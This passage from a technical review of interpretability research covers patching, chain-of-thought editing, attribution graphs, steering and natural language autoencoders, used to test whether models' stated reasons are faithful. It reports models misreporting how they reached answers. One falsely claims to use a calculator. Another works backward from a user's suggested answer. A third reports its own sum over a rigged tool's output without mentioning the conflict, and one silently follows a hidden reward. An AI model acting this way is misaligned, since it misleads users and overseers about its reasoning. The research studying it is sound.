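Position and depth account for most of the differences among the first three studies. Zhang's null result is probably due mainly to the choice of donor. The outcome measure also matters, because an average shift of 0.3 logits, like the one Zhou and colleagues found, would rarely change an answer. A study that counted changed answers could have reported that shift as no effect.

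The results for text tokens still conflict. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed only 1 of 100 answers from LLaVA-v1.5 by patching text tokens. Vankadaru and DuTell used a different set of pictures and changed up to 38% of the same model's picture-based answers by patching only the prompt tokens between the image and the last token. The patched activations in that test came from another picture of the same scene, not a recoloured copy, and they patched several layers at once. Either difference could explain the conflict, and neither study varied them one at a time. The share of the evidence that passed through these tokens also ranged from 4% in Fuyu to 60% in Gemma-3-12B.

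### Removing evidence and restoring it

In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' 900 patched runs, no answer moved from the usual colour to the colour in the picture. They describe the effect as one-directional, but every donor showed the object in its usual colour, so the patch had no altered colour to supply. The test also concerns the pictures the models got right, since a patch cannot shift an answer to the usual colour if the model has already given that colour.

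Explaining the failures requires a different experiment. A researcher would take an image of a blue banana that the model calls "yellow" and patch in activations from an image of a blue object that the model describes correctly. If the answer changed to "blue", that would show that the later layers can use a clear signal and that the original signal must have been weaker or different. None of the four studies ran this experiment.

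Vankadaru and DuTell tried to push overridden answers back towards the picture by changing attention heads. They selected the 20 heads in each model that wrote most strongly towards the picture's answer at the last token, using half of the pictures, and tested them on the other half. The formula for each head was:

*new output = average output + s × (output − average output)*

With *s* = 0 the head contributes only its average, which is ablation. With *s* = 3 its response to the particular picture triples.

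Ablating the selected heads reversed between 1.8% and 25.2% of the answers that had followed the picture, depending on the model. Ablating random sets of heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. The 1.8% figure is for Gemma-3-12B, where half of the selected heads were in the first layer. Ablating 20 heads chosen by a different method reversed 7.4% in that model.

Tripling the heads' response recovered 12% to 33% of the overridden answers in the nine models tested, and did better than random sets of heads in eight of them. On a second set of pictures, it did better than random sets in only five models, and it also reversed 3% to 12% of answers that had correctly followed the picture.

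Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that removing the picture's influence is far easier than restoring it. The percentages for heads alone don't show this, because amplification changed a larger share of its target answers than ablation did. The two figures also have different denominators, and tripling is a bigger change than removal.

Their other experiments support the conclusion better. Removing a set of 256 directions from the image tokens of three LLaVA models changed 34% to 42% of picture-based answers, but only 3% to 5% of answers in which the picture was overridden. Sharpening the unexpected object or raising its contrast didn't help any of nine models, but restoring the object in a heavily blurred picture raised the share of picture-based answers by 10 to 35 percentage points. A clear picture apparently already gives the model all the visual information it can use, so a correction has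 to change later processing.

Steering has had modest success at this. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added the difference between recoloured and ordinary pictures to the activations of every token, which raised accuracy on 293 pictures by 1.4 percentage points for LLaVA-v1.5 and 3.4 points for both InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL. In InternVL2, it corrected 16 wrong answers but made 6 correct ones wrong. These figures are for the best of five layers in each model, so they somewhat overstate the effect. In InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, the best layer came well before the point where the picture's answer overtakes the usual one, which suggests that steering may work better before the competing answers have formed. In LLaVA-v1.5, the best layer came only just before that point.

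### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can change an answer just by disrupting the model. In InternVL3-8B, Zhang found one exception to the null result, an attention head whose patching corrected 16 of 50 errors. Replacing the head's output with random numbers of the same overall size corrected 7, and replacing it with zeros corrected 5, although neither replacement contains information about any picture. With only two possible answers, disrupting whatever produces a wrong answer can switch the model to the right one. The difference between 16 and 7 could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.056). Patching another head in the same layer corrected none, so the location matters, but the head may affect the answer without encoding the right one.

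Random controls can also show that a method is unsuitable for a model. In Gemma-3-12B, Vankadaru and DuTell reversed 30% of the picture-based answers by removing the directions they thought carried the evidence, but 48% by removing random directions.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2023) describes a less obvious problem that arises when researchers patch only part of an activation. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for a blue banana and −1 for a yellow one, but it has no effect on later layers. Later layers respond strongly to the second entry, but it is 0 for both bananas. Replacing the blue banana's whole activation, (1, 0), with the yellow banana's, (−1, 0), therefore does not change the model's output.

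Now suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The patch gives the blue banana's activation the yellow banana's value along the diagonal and leaves its value at right angles to the diagonal unchanged. The result is (0, −1), and neither banana produced a second entry of −1. The answer changes because the patch has used a difference that the model ignores to activate a dormant route. This makes the diagonal look like the direction that carries colour.

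Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. Both sides would probably accept that a patch along a few directions should be checked against a patch of the whole activation. If the partial patch has a much larger effect, there is a problem. Vankadaru and DuTell's 256 directions pass this check. In the LLaVA models, patching them reproduced 63% to 69% of the effect of removing colour, compared with 70% to 77% for the whole activation at the same tokens.

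Interventions can also miss information that the model uses. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified the attention heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little before did much of the copying instead. A researcher who looked only at the output would have underestimated how much the original heads contributed.

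Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL may show something similar. Patching all tokens shifted 82 of 100 answers, patching only the image tokens shifted 57, and patching only the text tokens shifted none. The text tokens still carried information, since in roughly 25 cases leaving them unpatched was enough to prevent the shift. When only the text tokens were patched, the model could still draw on the image tokens.

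A null result therefore shows only that replacing these activations, at this layer and with this donor, seldom changed the measured outcome by much. The model may still have used the information at another position or layer, had a second copy of it, or moved towards the right answer without reaching it.

### Overlooked, outweighed or concealed

When a model encodes the banana's blue colour but answers "yellow", it may not have used the blue at all, or the usual colour may have outweighed it. Patching can distinguish these cases if the researcher measures the margin. Zhou and colleagues' small model seems closer to not using the altered counts, since the pictures moved its margin so little.

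Vankadaru and DuTell's results look more like evidence being outweighed. The evidence reached the last token even when it lost, and the depth at which it arrived did not differ detectably with which answer won. However, they mapped only pictures in which removing the colour changed the margin by at least half a logit, so their sample leaves out the cases where colour had no influence.

Vankadaru and DuTell also compared these pictures with others in which the expected answer was correct. In most models, the evidence reached the last token at about the same depth for both sets. This suggests that prior override happens on the model's ordinary route for reading pictures, though a separate mechanism could still act on the evidence afterwards. They cite work by Lietzow and colleagues, who found attention heads whose removal reversed most answers based on the usual association. Such experiments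 bear on claim 5, that something other than the stated reason produced the answer.

Finding that the blue was overlooked or outweighed does not show that the model knew the right colour and concealed it. If the blue never affected the answer, the result suggests that the model neglected it. Showing concealment would require evidence that the model treated the banana as blue (claim 3) and that its false answer served to mislead (claim 6). A researcher could look for an activation that makes the model choose blue paint for the fruit, then test whether the model still says "yellow" because of what it represents about its audience. None of the four studies attempted anything like this.

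They also measured only the answer. The explanation's tokens can still draw on the image tokens, so evidence that had no effect on the word "yellow" could affect the reasons that follow it.

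## Interventions that test whether the stated reasons produced the answer

To support claim 5, a test must examine the stated reason as well as the evidence. Patching the blue out of the activations shows how the colour affected the answer but does not examine the explanation. Other experiments therefore change the written reasoning, trace the computation behind it, or impose a decision and see how the model justifies it.

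### Changing the written steps

The simplest test is to edit a chain of thought and have the model answer again. Lanham and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023 with *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model wasn't relying on the text. This reliance varied with the task and the size of the model.

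A model may keep its answer when researchers remove its reasoning but change it when they substitute flawed reasoning, as Cox and colleagues found with anachronisms. On questions about sport, however, removing Gemma 2 9B's reasoning changed 52% of its answers and substituting flawed reasoning changed 54%, so its answers often depended on its own reasoning.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, edited single steps. They had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers and prepared 256 chains of thought in the model's usual style. For 123 + 456, the steps would be:

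*123 + 400 = 523, 523 + 50 = 573, 573 + 6 = 579*

If the second 523 becomes 623, a model that computes each sum from the numbers just before it should write 673. On average, the model's output followed the edit in 39.3% of cases. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied an altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

Kang and colleagues conclude that in those other cases the model had reached its answer independently of the chain of thought. That conclusion is too strong, because the edit left the earlier steps in place. A model given "573 + 6" followed by a wrong total can add the two numbers again, in which case its answer still comes from the written reasoning.

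They also let the model continue after an edit and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and in 3.3% it carried the error through to a wrong answer. The other 23.3% look more like justification. In some, the model kept the error but still gave the right sum. In others, it worked the error into an unnecessary step, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. A language model that labelled all 3,072 continuations put 21.7% in these two groups.

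The model may have made the corrections by checking the arithmetic in front of it or by comparing the result with a sum it already had. All these continuations also follow an edit, so they may not show what the model does when nobody has edited its reasoning.

### Unlearning the content of a step

Deleting a sentence from the text does not delete what the model knows. If a chain of thought about penguins includes "penguins are adapted to the cold", the model can still retrieve that fact after the sentence is gone. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the model's parameters:

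1. The model writes a chain of thought and answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers split the chain into sentences.
3. They train a copy of the model to make one sentence less probable, changing only one matrix in each feed-forward block.
4. They ask the copy for its answer without any reasoning.

They repeat steps 3 and 4 for every sentence, starting from the original model each time. If unlearning any one sentence changes the answer, the chain counts as faithful. A finer score measures how much each sentence matters:

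*importance of a sentence = probability of the original answer before unlearning − its probability afterwards*

The training must make the target sentence less probable without damaging the rest of the model. For Llama-3-8B, the sentence's probability fell by an average of 21% to 48%, depending on the dataset. On unrelated questions from the same dataset, at least 95.7% of answers stayed the same, and the model's MMLU score fell only from 63.9 to 63.8.

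Tutek and colleagues report that unlearning frequently changed the answers of the four models they tested. They treat the rate of changed answers as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an unchanged answer could mean that the unlearning was too weak, that the model had a second line of reasoning, or that the stated reasoning played no part. The test can therefore support an explanation but cannot show that it is a rationalization.

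The unlearning test examines the answer the model gives without writing any reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that the test applies only when this answer matches the one given with reasoning, so it excludes cases where writing out the reasoning changed the answer. The study uses the test on answers that follow a hint the reasoning doesn't mention. If making the model unlearn a stated step changes such an answer, both the step's content and the hint probably contributed, so the explanation is incomplete rather than a rationalization.

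### Comparing the causes of the answer and the explanation

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used activation patching to test whether an answer and the explanation written after it depend on the same activations. They changed a few words in a question so that a different answer became correct. Then they restored activations from the original run, one token and layer at a time, and measured how far each patch brought back the original answer. They did the same for the words of the original explanation. This gives two lists of effects, *a* for the answer and *e* for the explanation, and the score is the cosine similarity between them:

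*causal faithfulness = (a · e) / (length of a × length of e)*

Suppose there are only three places to patch, with effects of (0.6, 0.1, 0) on the answer and (0.1, 0.5, 0.2) on the explanation. The score is about 0.33, because the answer depends mostly on the first place and the explanation mostly on the second. Proportional effects would give a score of 1.

Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 2, before and after training as chat assistants. On commonsense questions, the chat versions scored higher: 0.25 against 0.13 for the smallest model, 0.39 against 0.18 for the middle one and 0.37 against 0.34 for the largest. But an earlier measure, which compares the importance of the input words without patching, gave 0.89 for the middle chat model and 0.15 for the largest. Yeo and colleagues argue that the earlier measure is unreliable because it tests the model on unnatural combinations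 of words. Still, the two measures disagree so much that it is hard to treat either score as a direct measurement of faithfulness.

The score also does not account for what the explanation says. The explanations "The blue decided my answer" and "I ignored the blue" could depend on the same image patches, although at most one of them is true. An accurate explanation may depend on things that had no effect on the answer, such as the user's request for reasons. A low score is therefore weak evidence for claim 5.

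### Attribution graphs

If the stated reasons did not produce the answer, these tests do not identify what did. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs to try to trace the model's actual steps (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

Individual neurons in a feed-forward block are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network to reproduce the blocks' outputs using features, which are units that are mostly inactive on any given prompt and often correspond to a recognizable concept. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so one that responds to mentions of Texas is labeled "Texas".

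Researchers can also copy features from one run to another. Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a small set from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. This made the answers to mathematics problems more probable in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in the much smaller Pythia-70M.

Replacing the original model's feed-forward blocks with the features gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy predictions. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms that make up the difference, and copy the attention weights from the original run. The output then matches exactly, though the replacement may still compute it differently.

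The graph connects the features active on that prompt. Each connection, or edge, has a strength:

*effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t*

If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Because a full graph can have millions of edges, the researchers keep only the parts that most affect the output.

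The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so researchers test it on that model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time. They asked it to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, it answered "Sacramento".

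An experiment like this could settle whether the model in the Canberra example works out the country first or goes directly to the capital. For Dallas, the model did both. The graph contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the path through Texas, so an explanation that mentions only Texas would be true but incomplete.

### Three arithmetic problems

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model finds the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it using the square root of 64, and the written step describes a calculation the model carried out.

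The second problem requires the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. It writes that it used a calculator, although it has none, and gives a number. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a calculation in the graph and describe the answer as a guess. They call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without regard for the truth. The graph may have missed something, such as a preference for digits that are common in cosines. The claim about the calculator is false either way, and we can tell that without looking inside the model.

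In the third problem, the model has to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user says that they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model states that the cosine is about 0.8, which gives the user's answer when multiplied by 5. According to the graph, the model worked backward from the user's answer. Features for the user's "4" and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 activate features for dividing by 5, which promote "0.8".

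Two experiments make it unlikely that 0.8 was a rough estimate of the cosine, even though the correct value is close, at about 0.755 with the angle in radians. First, suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 in the original model moved its response away from 0.8. Second, when Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer that the user suggested, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new suggestion. A genuine estimate would have stayed the same. When they varied the suggestion in the square-root problem, the model expressed some doubts but still found that the square root of 64 is 8.

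There is good evidence that this explanation is a rationalization. The chain of thought presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation, but the model derived it from the user's suggestion. The calculation cannot also have produced the answer, because the model cannot perform it.

The evidence does not show that the model lied, because none of the experiments tested whether it represented 0.8 as false (claim 3) or whether the mismatch served to mislead (claim 6). Sycophancy is a plausible reason for working backward, but, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, the graph does not show why the model used the suggestion. They also describe the example as somewhat artificial and say they had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor often would not have.

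### What an attribution graph can miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even a successful graph captures only a small part of the model's computation. They conclude that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

The method's biggest gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It copies the attention weights from the original run, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows the label "(B)", but didn't show how the model had recognized 1945 as the right year. This seriously limits the method's use for studying rationalization, since most hint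 tests use multiple-choice questions.

Researchers also cannot trace an important step back past an error term, because nothing in the graph leads into it. In one prompt with deliberately garbled spelling, error terms made up almost the entire graph at the affected words.

The graph can also make a computation look shorter than it was. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose workings were known. The replacement could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps with the same output, and the penalty that keeps most features inactive can encourage this. The study also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models.

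That kind of error could make a faithful explanation look like a rationalization. Suppose a model works out "Australia" before "Canberra" and says so. If the graph merges the two steps into a direct association, the stated reason will seem invented. A missing step is therefore weaker evidence than a step that appears in the graph and has the predicted effect when researchers suppress it. For the same reason, the case of the user's suggestion is more convincing than the case of the guessed cosine.

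### Steering a decision before the reasoning

Researchers can also supply the omitted cause by steering the model's activations, much as they do with a hint. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two reasoning models call a software tool or reply without one, using the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. Linear probes predicted the decision before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark.

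They then steered the models towards or away from a tool call, using the difference between the average activations before decisions to call a tool and before decisions not to. The table shows how many of the 100 decisions in each direction changed at the strongest setting.

| Model | Benchmark | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
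| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so disturbance alone did not cause the effect.

In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen replies that it cannot play music. With steering, it writes that the tool doesn't match the request but that the user may want the song anyway, then sets the volume to 100.

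Two language models acting as judges compared the steered and unsteered responses and sorted the differences into six categories. They agreed on 161 of the 215 decisions that had changed in favour of a tool. In 108 of these, the steered model had invented facts or intentions to support the call, and in 48 it had mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. The judges also agreed on 88 decisions that had changed against using a tool. Only 4 of these fell into those two categories, while 61 involved extra hedging or visible wavering. The paper's conclusion that the reasoning often rationalizes the change therefore fits induced tool calls much better than suppressed ones. The judges also knew which way the researchers had steered the model, which may have influenced them.

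Cox and colleagues changed more answers by steering models along the direction of their early probe than by steering equally hard in random directions at right angles to it. Some of the steered reasoning supported the new answer with a false premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases, the premises were true but the answer contradicted them. For example, one model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

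Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises show intact reasoning, because a damaged model would not choose falsehoods that fit its conclusion. But steering often damaged the reasoning. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, the judge found 47 with false premises that supported the answer, 40 with true premises that did not, and 108 with false premises that did not. This last, incoherent kind became more common as the steering got stronger.

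The limes example suggests that steering can change an answer without first changing the reasons. However, Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards "yes" or "no" instead of changing an earlier decision. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. Their method also had almost no effect on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, even on anachronisms, where the early probe had an AUC above 0.9. Han and colleagues also tried steering, but their intervention failed its own checks, so they do not count it as evidence against Cox and colleagues' findings.

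Both studies leave open whether unsteered models behave this way. Adding the steering direction once is enough to move the average activation for one decision to the average for the other. Esakkiraja and colleagues added it 4 to 12 times, and 10 to 30 times for GLM on BFCL. At the weakest settings, only 3% to 29% of decisions changed when the models reasoned before acting. The most striking results therefore come from activations far from those that usually accompany either decision.

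Steering shows that these models can write a justification for a decision that a researcher imposed on them. The choice-blindness experiment supports a similar conclusion about people, but neither result measures how often this happens outside experiments. Steering also doesn't prove that the written reasons had no effect on the decision, because it may have changed the reasoning, which then led to the tool call. A researcher could test this by giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model and letting it decide. If the copy also set the volume to 100, the text alone would be enough to produce the call. Neither study reports such a test.

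### When an answer has two sufficient causes

Tests that remove a stated reason also face a more general problem, which philosophers call overdetermination. If an answer has two causes and either would have been enough, removing one leaves the answer unchanged, even though it was a real cause. Suppose a model solves a problem by a valid derivation, but the prompt also contains a leaked answer key. If a researcher corrupts the derivation and the answer stays the same, it may look as though the derivation did not contribute to it.

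It helps to remove each cause separately and then both together, and to record logits as well as answers. The table shows invented margins between the correct answer and its closest rival in three situations.

| What happens in the model | Both present | Derivation removed | Answer key removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer key matters | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both contribute | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
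| One does the work and the other is a backup | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Only the first row shows a clear rationalization, assuming the explanation leaves out the answer key. In the second row, removing either cause halves the margin but leaves the answer unchanged. With two possible answers, halving the margin from 8 to 4 lowers the probability only from 99.97% to 98.2%. Counting changed answers, or looking only for large shifts in probability, would therefore wrongly suggest that neither cause mattered.

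The third row is harder to interpret because its numbers would be the same whether the derivation produced the answer and the answer key was the backup, or the reverse. Removing causes cannot show which one the model used in the original run, because each removal can activate the backup.

Kang and colleagues' later experiments address this problem by preventing the model from shifting its attention. On the second addition step, editing a number in the text had produced the corresponding altered sum in only 21.1% of cases. They suspected that the model was detecting the inconsistency and attending to something else. So they repeated the edits but forced the model to use attention weights recorded on other, unedited problems. The altered sum then appeared in 73.3% of cases, compared with 14.7% when the weights came from edited runs, so fixing the weights was not enough by itself to produce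 the increase.

This suggests that the model normally relies on the written step and switches to another route when someone tampers with it. The ordinary editing test would then greatly underestimate how faithful the reasoning was. In another experiment that supports this view, Kang and colleagues patched the altered number into the activations and found that it had the most influence in layers 5 to 19. In earlier layers, the model could apparently still adjust to the change, and in later layers it was too late to affect the result.

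Of these designs, fixing the attention weights addresses the objection about backups most directly, but combining edited text with attention weights from unedited text also puts the model in an unusual state. Kang and colleagues tested this design on three-digit addition, using chains of thought in a fixed format so that the weights from one problem would fit another. For ordinary reasoning, one could use the weights from the same response before the edit, as long as the edit didn't change the number of tokens.

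Researchers can instead use attribution graphs, which describe a run with nothing removed. The Dallas graph shows both the path through Texas and the direct path. If the graph is accurate, researchers can see that both paths contributed without disabling either.

Researchers can also choose cases where the stated reason could not have produced the answer, such as the unknown cosine and the blue banana. If the colour of the banana in the picture had decided the answer, the model would have said "blue". An ordinary yellow banana is a much harder case, because the colour in the picture and the usual colour both lead to "yellow". If the model says it looked at the fruit, that may well be true, even if it would have said "yellow" without looking.

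## Methods that translate activations into words

A probe can only detect a property that a researcher has thought to look for, and an attribution graph is hard to interpret without some idea of what it might show. Anthropic published natural language autoencoders in May 2026 and the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Both turn an activation into words without requiring a researcher to specify what to look for. Their output is easy to read, but it can be false, so it is not a reliable transcript of the model's thoughts.

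### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation. Anthropic calls the description an "explanation", but "readout" is less confusing because the text describes an activation and doesn't give the model's reasons for an answer.

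If *h* is the original activation and *z* is the readout, both copies train to reduce the same error:

*loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²*

The usual measure of success compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

*share of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − average activation‖²*

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give an error of 0.15, the share of error removed is 0.70. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

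An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses brought the share of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer was then trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote several readouts for each activation and received a higher reward for those that led to better reconstructions, with no check on whether they were true. The reconstructor learned from the same readouts.

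### Accurate reconstruction from false sentences

If a verbalizer described every activation from a blue banana as "a yellow taxi at night" and used those words for nothing else, the reconstructor could learn which activations they stood for and rebuild them well. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. They compare this to the problem with chains of thought, which a model learns to produce alongside a process and people take as a report on that process.

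Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer hides information in its wording. Paraphrasing the readouts, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is evidence against hidden information of this kind. The test doesn't establish that the readouts are true, because a false claim remains false after these changes and may still help the reconstructor.

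*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this possibility on Qwen2.5-7B. One autoencoder began with Claude's ordinary guesses and another with guesses Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. But when Claude Opus 4.8 checked the readouts against the text, it rated only 0.7% of the second autoencoder's claims as true. The first autoencoder's share of true claims was also low, having fallen from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

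This is probably partly because even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes that last word, explained 67% of the variance. The rest of a readout may therefore contribute little to the score.

In a more encouraging experiment from the same study, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's guesses, and the verbalizer learned to end its readouts the same way. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes doesn't help to tell activations apart. Training thus removes false statements that don't help with this task, though it can keep ones that do.

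Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate than the small autoencoder, whose claims were mostly false. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Yet it explained only 61% of the variance, less than the small autoencoder did. The two studies used different judges, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but they are not evidence that good reconstruction is a sign of truth.

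Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for better signs that a claim in a readout is true. They deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Repetition was more useful in practice. They ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier readouts repeated each claim in the final token's readout. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so they look for recurring themes and give little weight to details that appear only once.

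This rule has two weaknesses. First, a verbalizer's habitual phrases also recur, as the sentence about Carthage did before reinforcement learning removed it. Second, the researchers could check only claims about the text. If a readout mentions a Korean king, anyone can look for him in the passage, but they can't check a claim about an intention to deceive that way.

Attempts to train away the false claims have the same limit. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones during a short final phase of training, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the readouts became vague. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports a similar improvement from a reward based on exact matches in the text. Either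 method could make readouts more credible without making their claims about the model's reasoning more accurate.

Other tests suggest that readouts are largely about the input. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports Anurin's finding that Anthropic's publicly released autoencoders mostly summarize the text the model has read. It also describes a similar method that Chalnev invented independently. Chalnev's readouts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the readouts did.

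### The rigged calculator

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored tool outputs that were wrong or surprising. In the case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but it also told the model to report results accurately.

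This looks like a case of "saw but lied". The model had the tool's result, which the user could not see, and reported something else. The readout also contains references to deception and to knowing that something is incorrect.

But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found those references only at the token where the model gives the misreported answer, not before it, so they think the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. The other readouts suggest that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that result.

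The researchers checked this account with an attribution graph, which doesn't depend on the verbalizer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both this earlier result and the tool's 492, but its own result had more influence and outweighed the feature for "ends in 92".

The graph is good evidence that the model gave the answer it had calculated itself, 491. That answer was correct, and nothing suggests that the model believed the answer was 492, so it did not lie about the sum. But a user who asked for a tool would naturally assume that 491 came from the tool. If the model presented it that way, it gave a false account of how it got the answer, and that account would be a rationalization even if the model did not intend to mislead.

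The graph shows how 91 became more likely than 92 at one token, but not why the model never mentioned the mismatch. It also can't show why the model attended more strongly to its own result, because attribution graphs don't explain attention.

The timing of the references to deception also doesn't settle whether the model had a plan. The lack of earlier references is only weak evidence that it had none, because readouts can miss things. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model wrote openly that it suspected it was being tested, yet the readouts at neighbouring tokens contained no sign of the suspicion. But the researchers have the least trust in themes that appear at a single token, and the verbalizer may have picked up the idea of deception from the system prompt's remark about hidden outputs.

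A helpful behavioural test would be to give the model the same problem and rigged tool, but tell it that the user can see the tool's output. If the model then mentioned 492, its original silence would seem to depend on what the user could find out. If it still reported 491 without comment, neglect would be the better explanation.

### Editing a readout to change the answer

An intervention can test whether a readout describes something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number when the formula was removed. The readouts indicated that the model had registered the reward for even numbers and was considering both odd and even answers.

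The researchers took readouts from the token that closes the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty", so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

*steering direction = reconstruction from the edited readout − reconstruction from the original*

They averaged this direction over five readouts and added it to the model's activation at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a push in a random direction, and it always gave a number.

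The edit didn't contain the word "odd" or any odd number, so it probably didn't just make a particular answer more likely. The result is good evidence that the direction carries information about reward that the model uses to choose its answer. It's weaker evidence that the original readout was accurate, because the reconstructor might produce an equally effective direction from any two sentences about rewarding and penalizing even numbers. A direction made from sentences the researchers wrote themselves would be a better comparison for testing this than a random direction.

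The behaviour is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface. In an earlier experiment, they edited a readout to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked only about half the time.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

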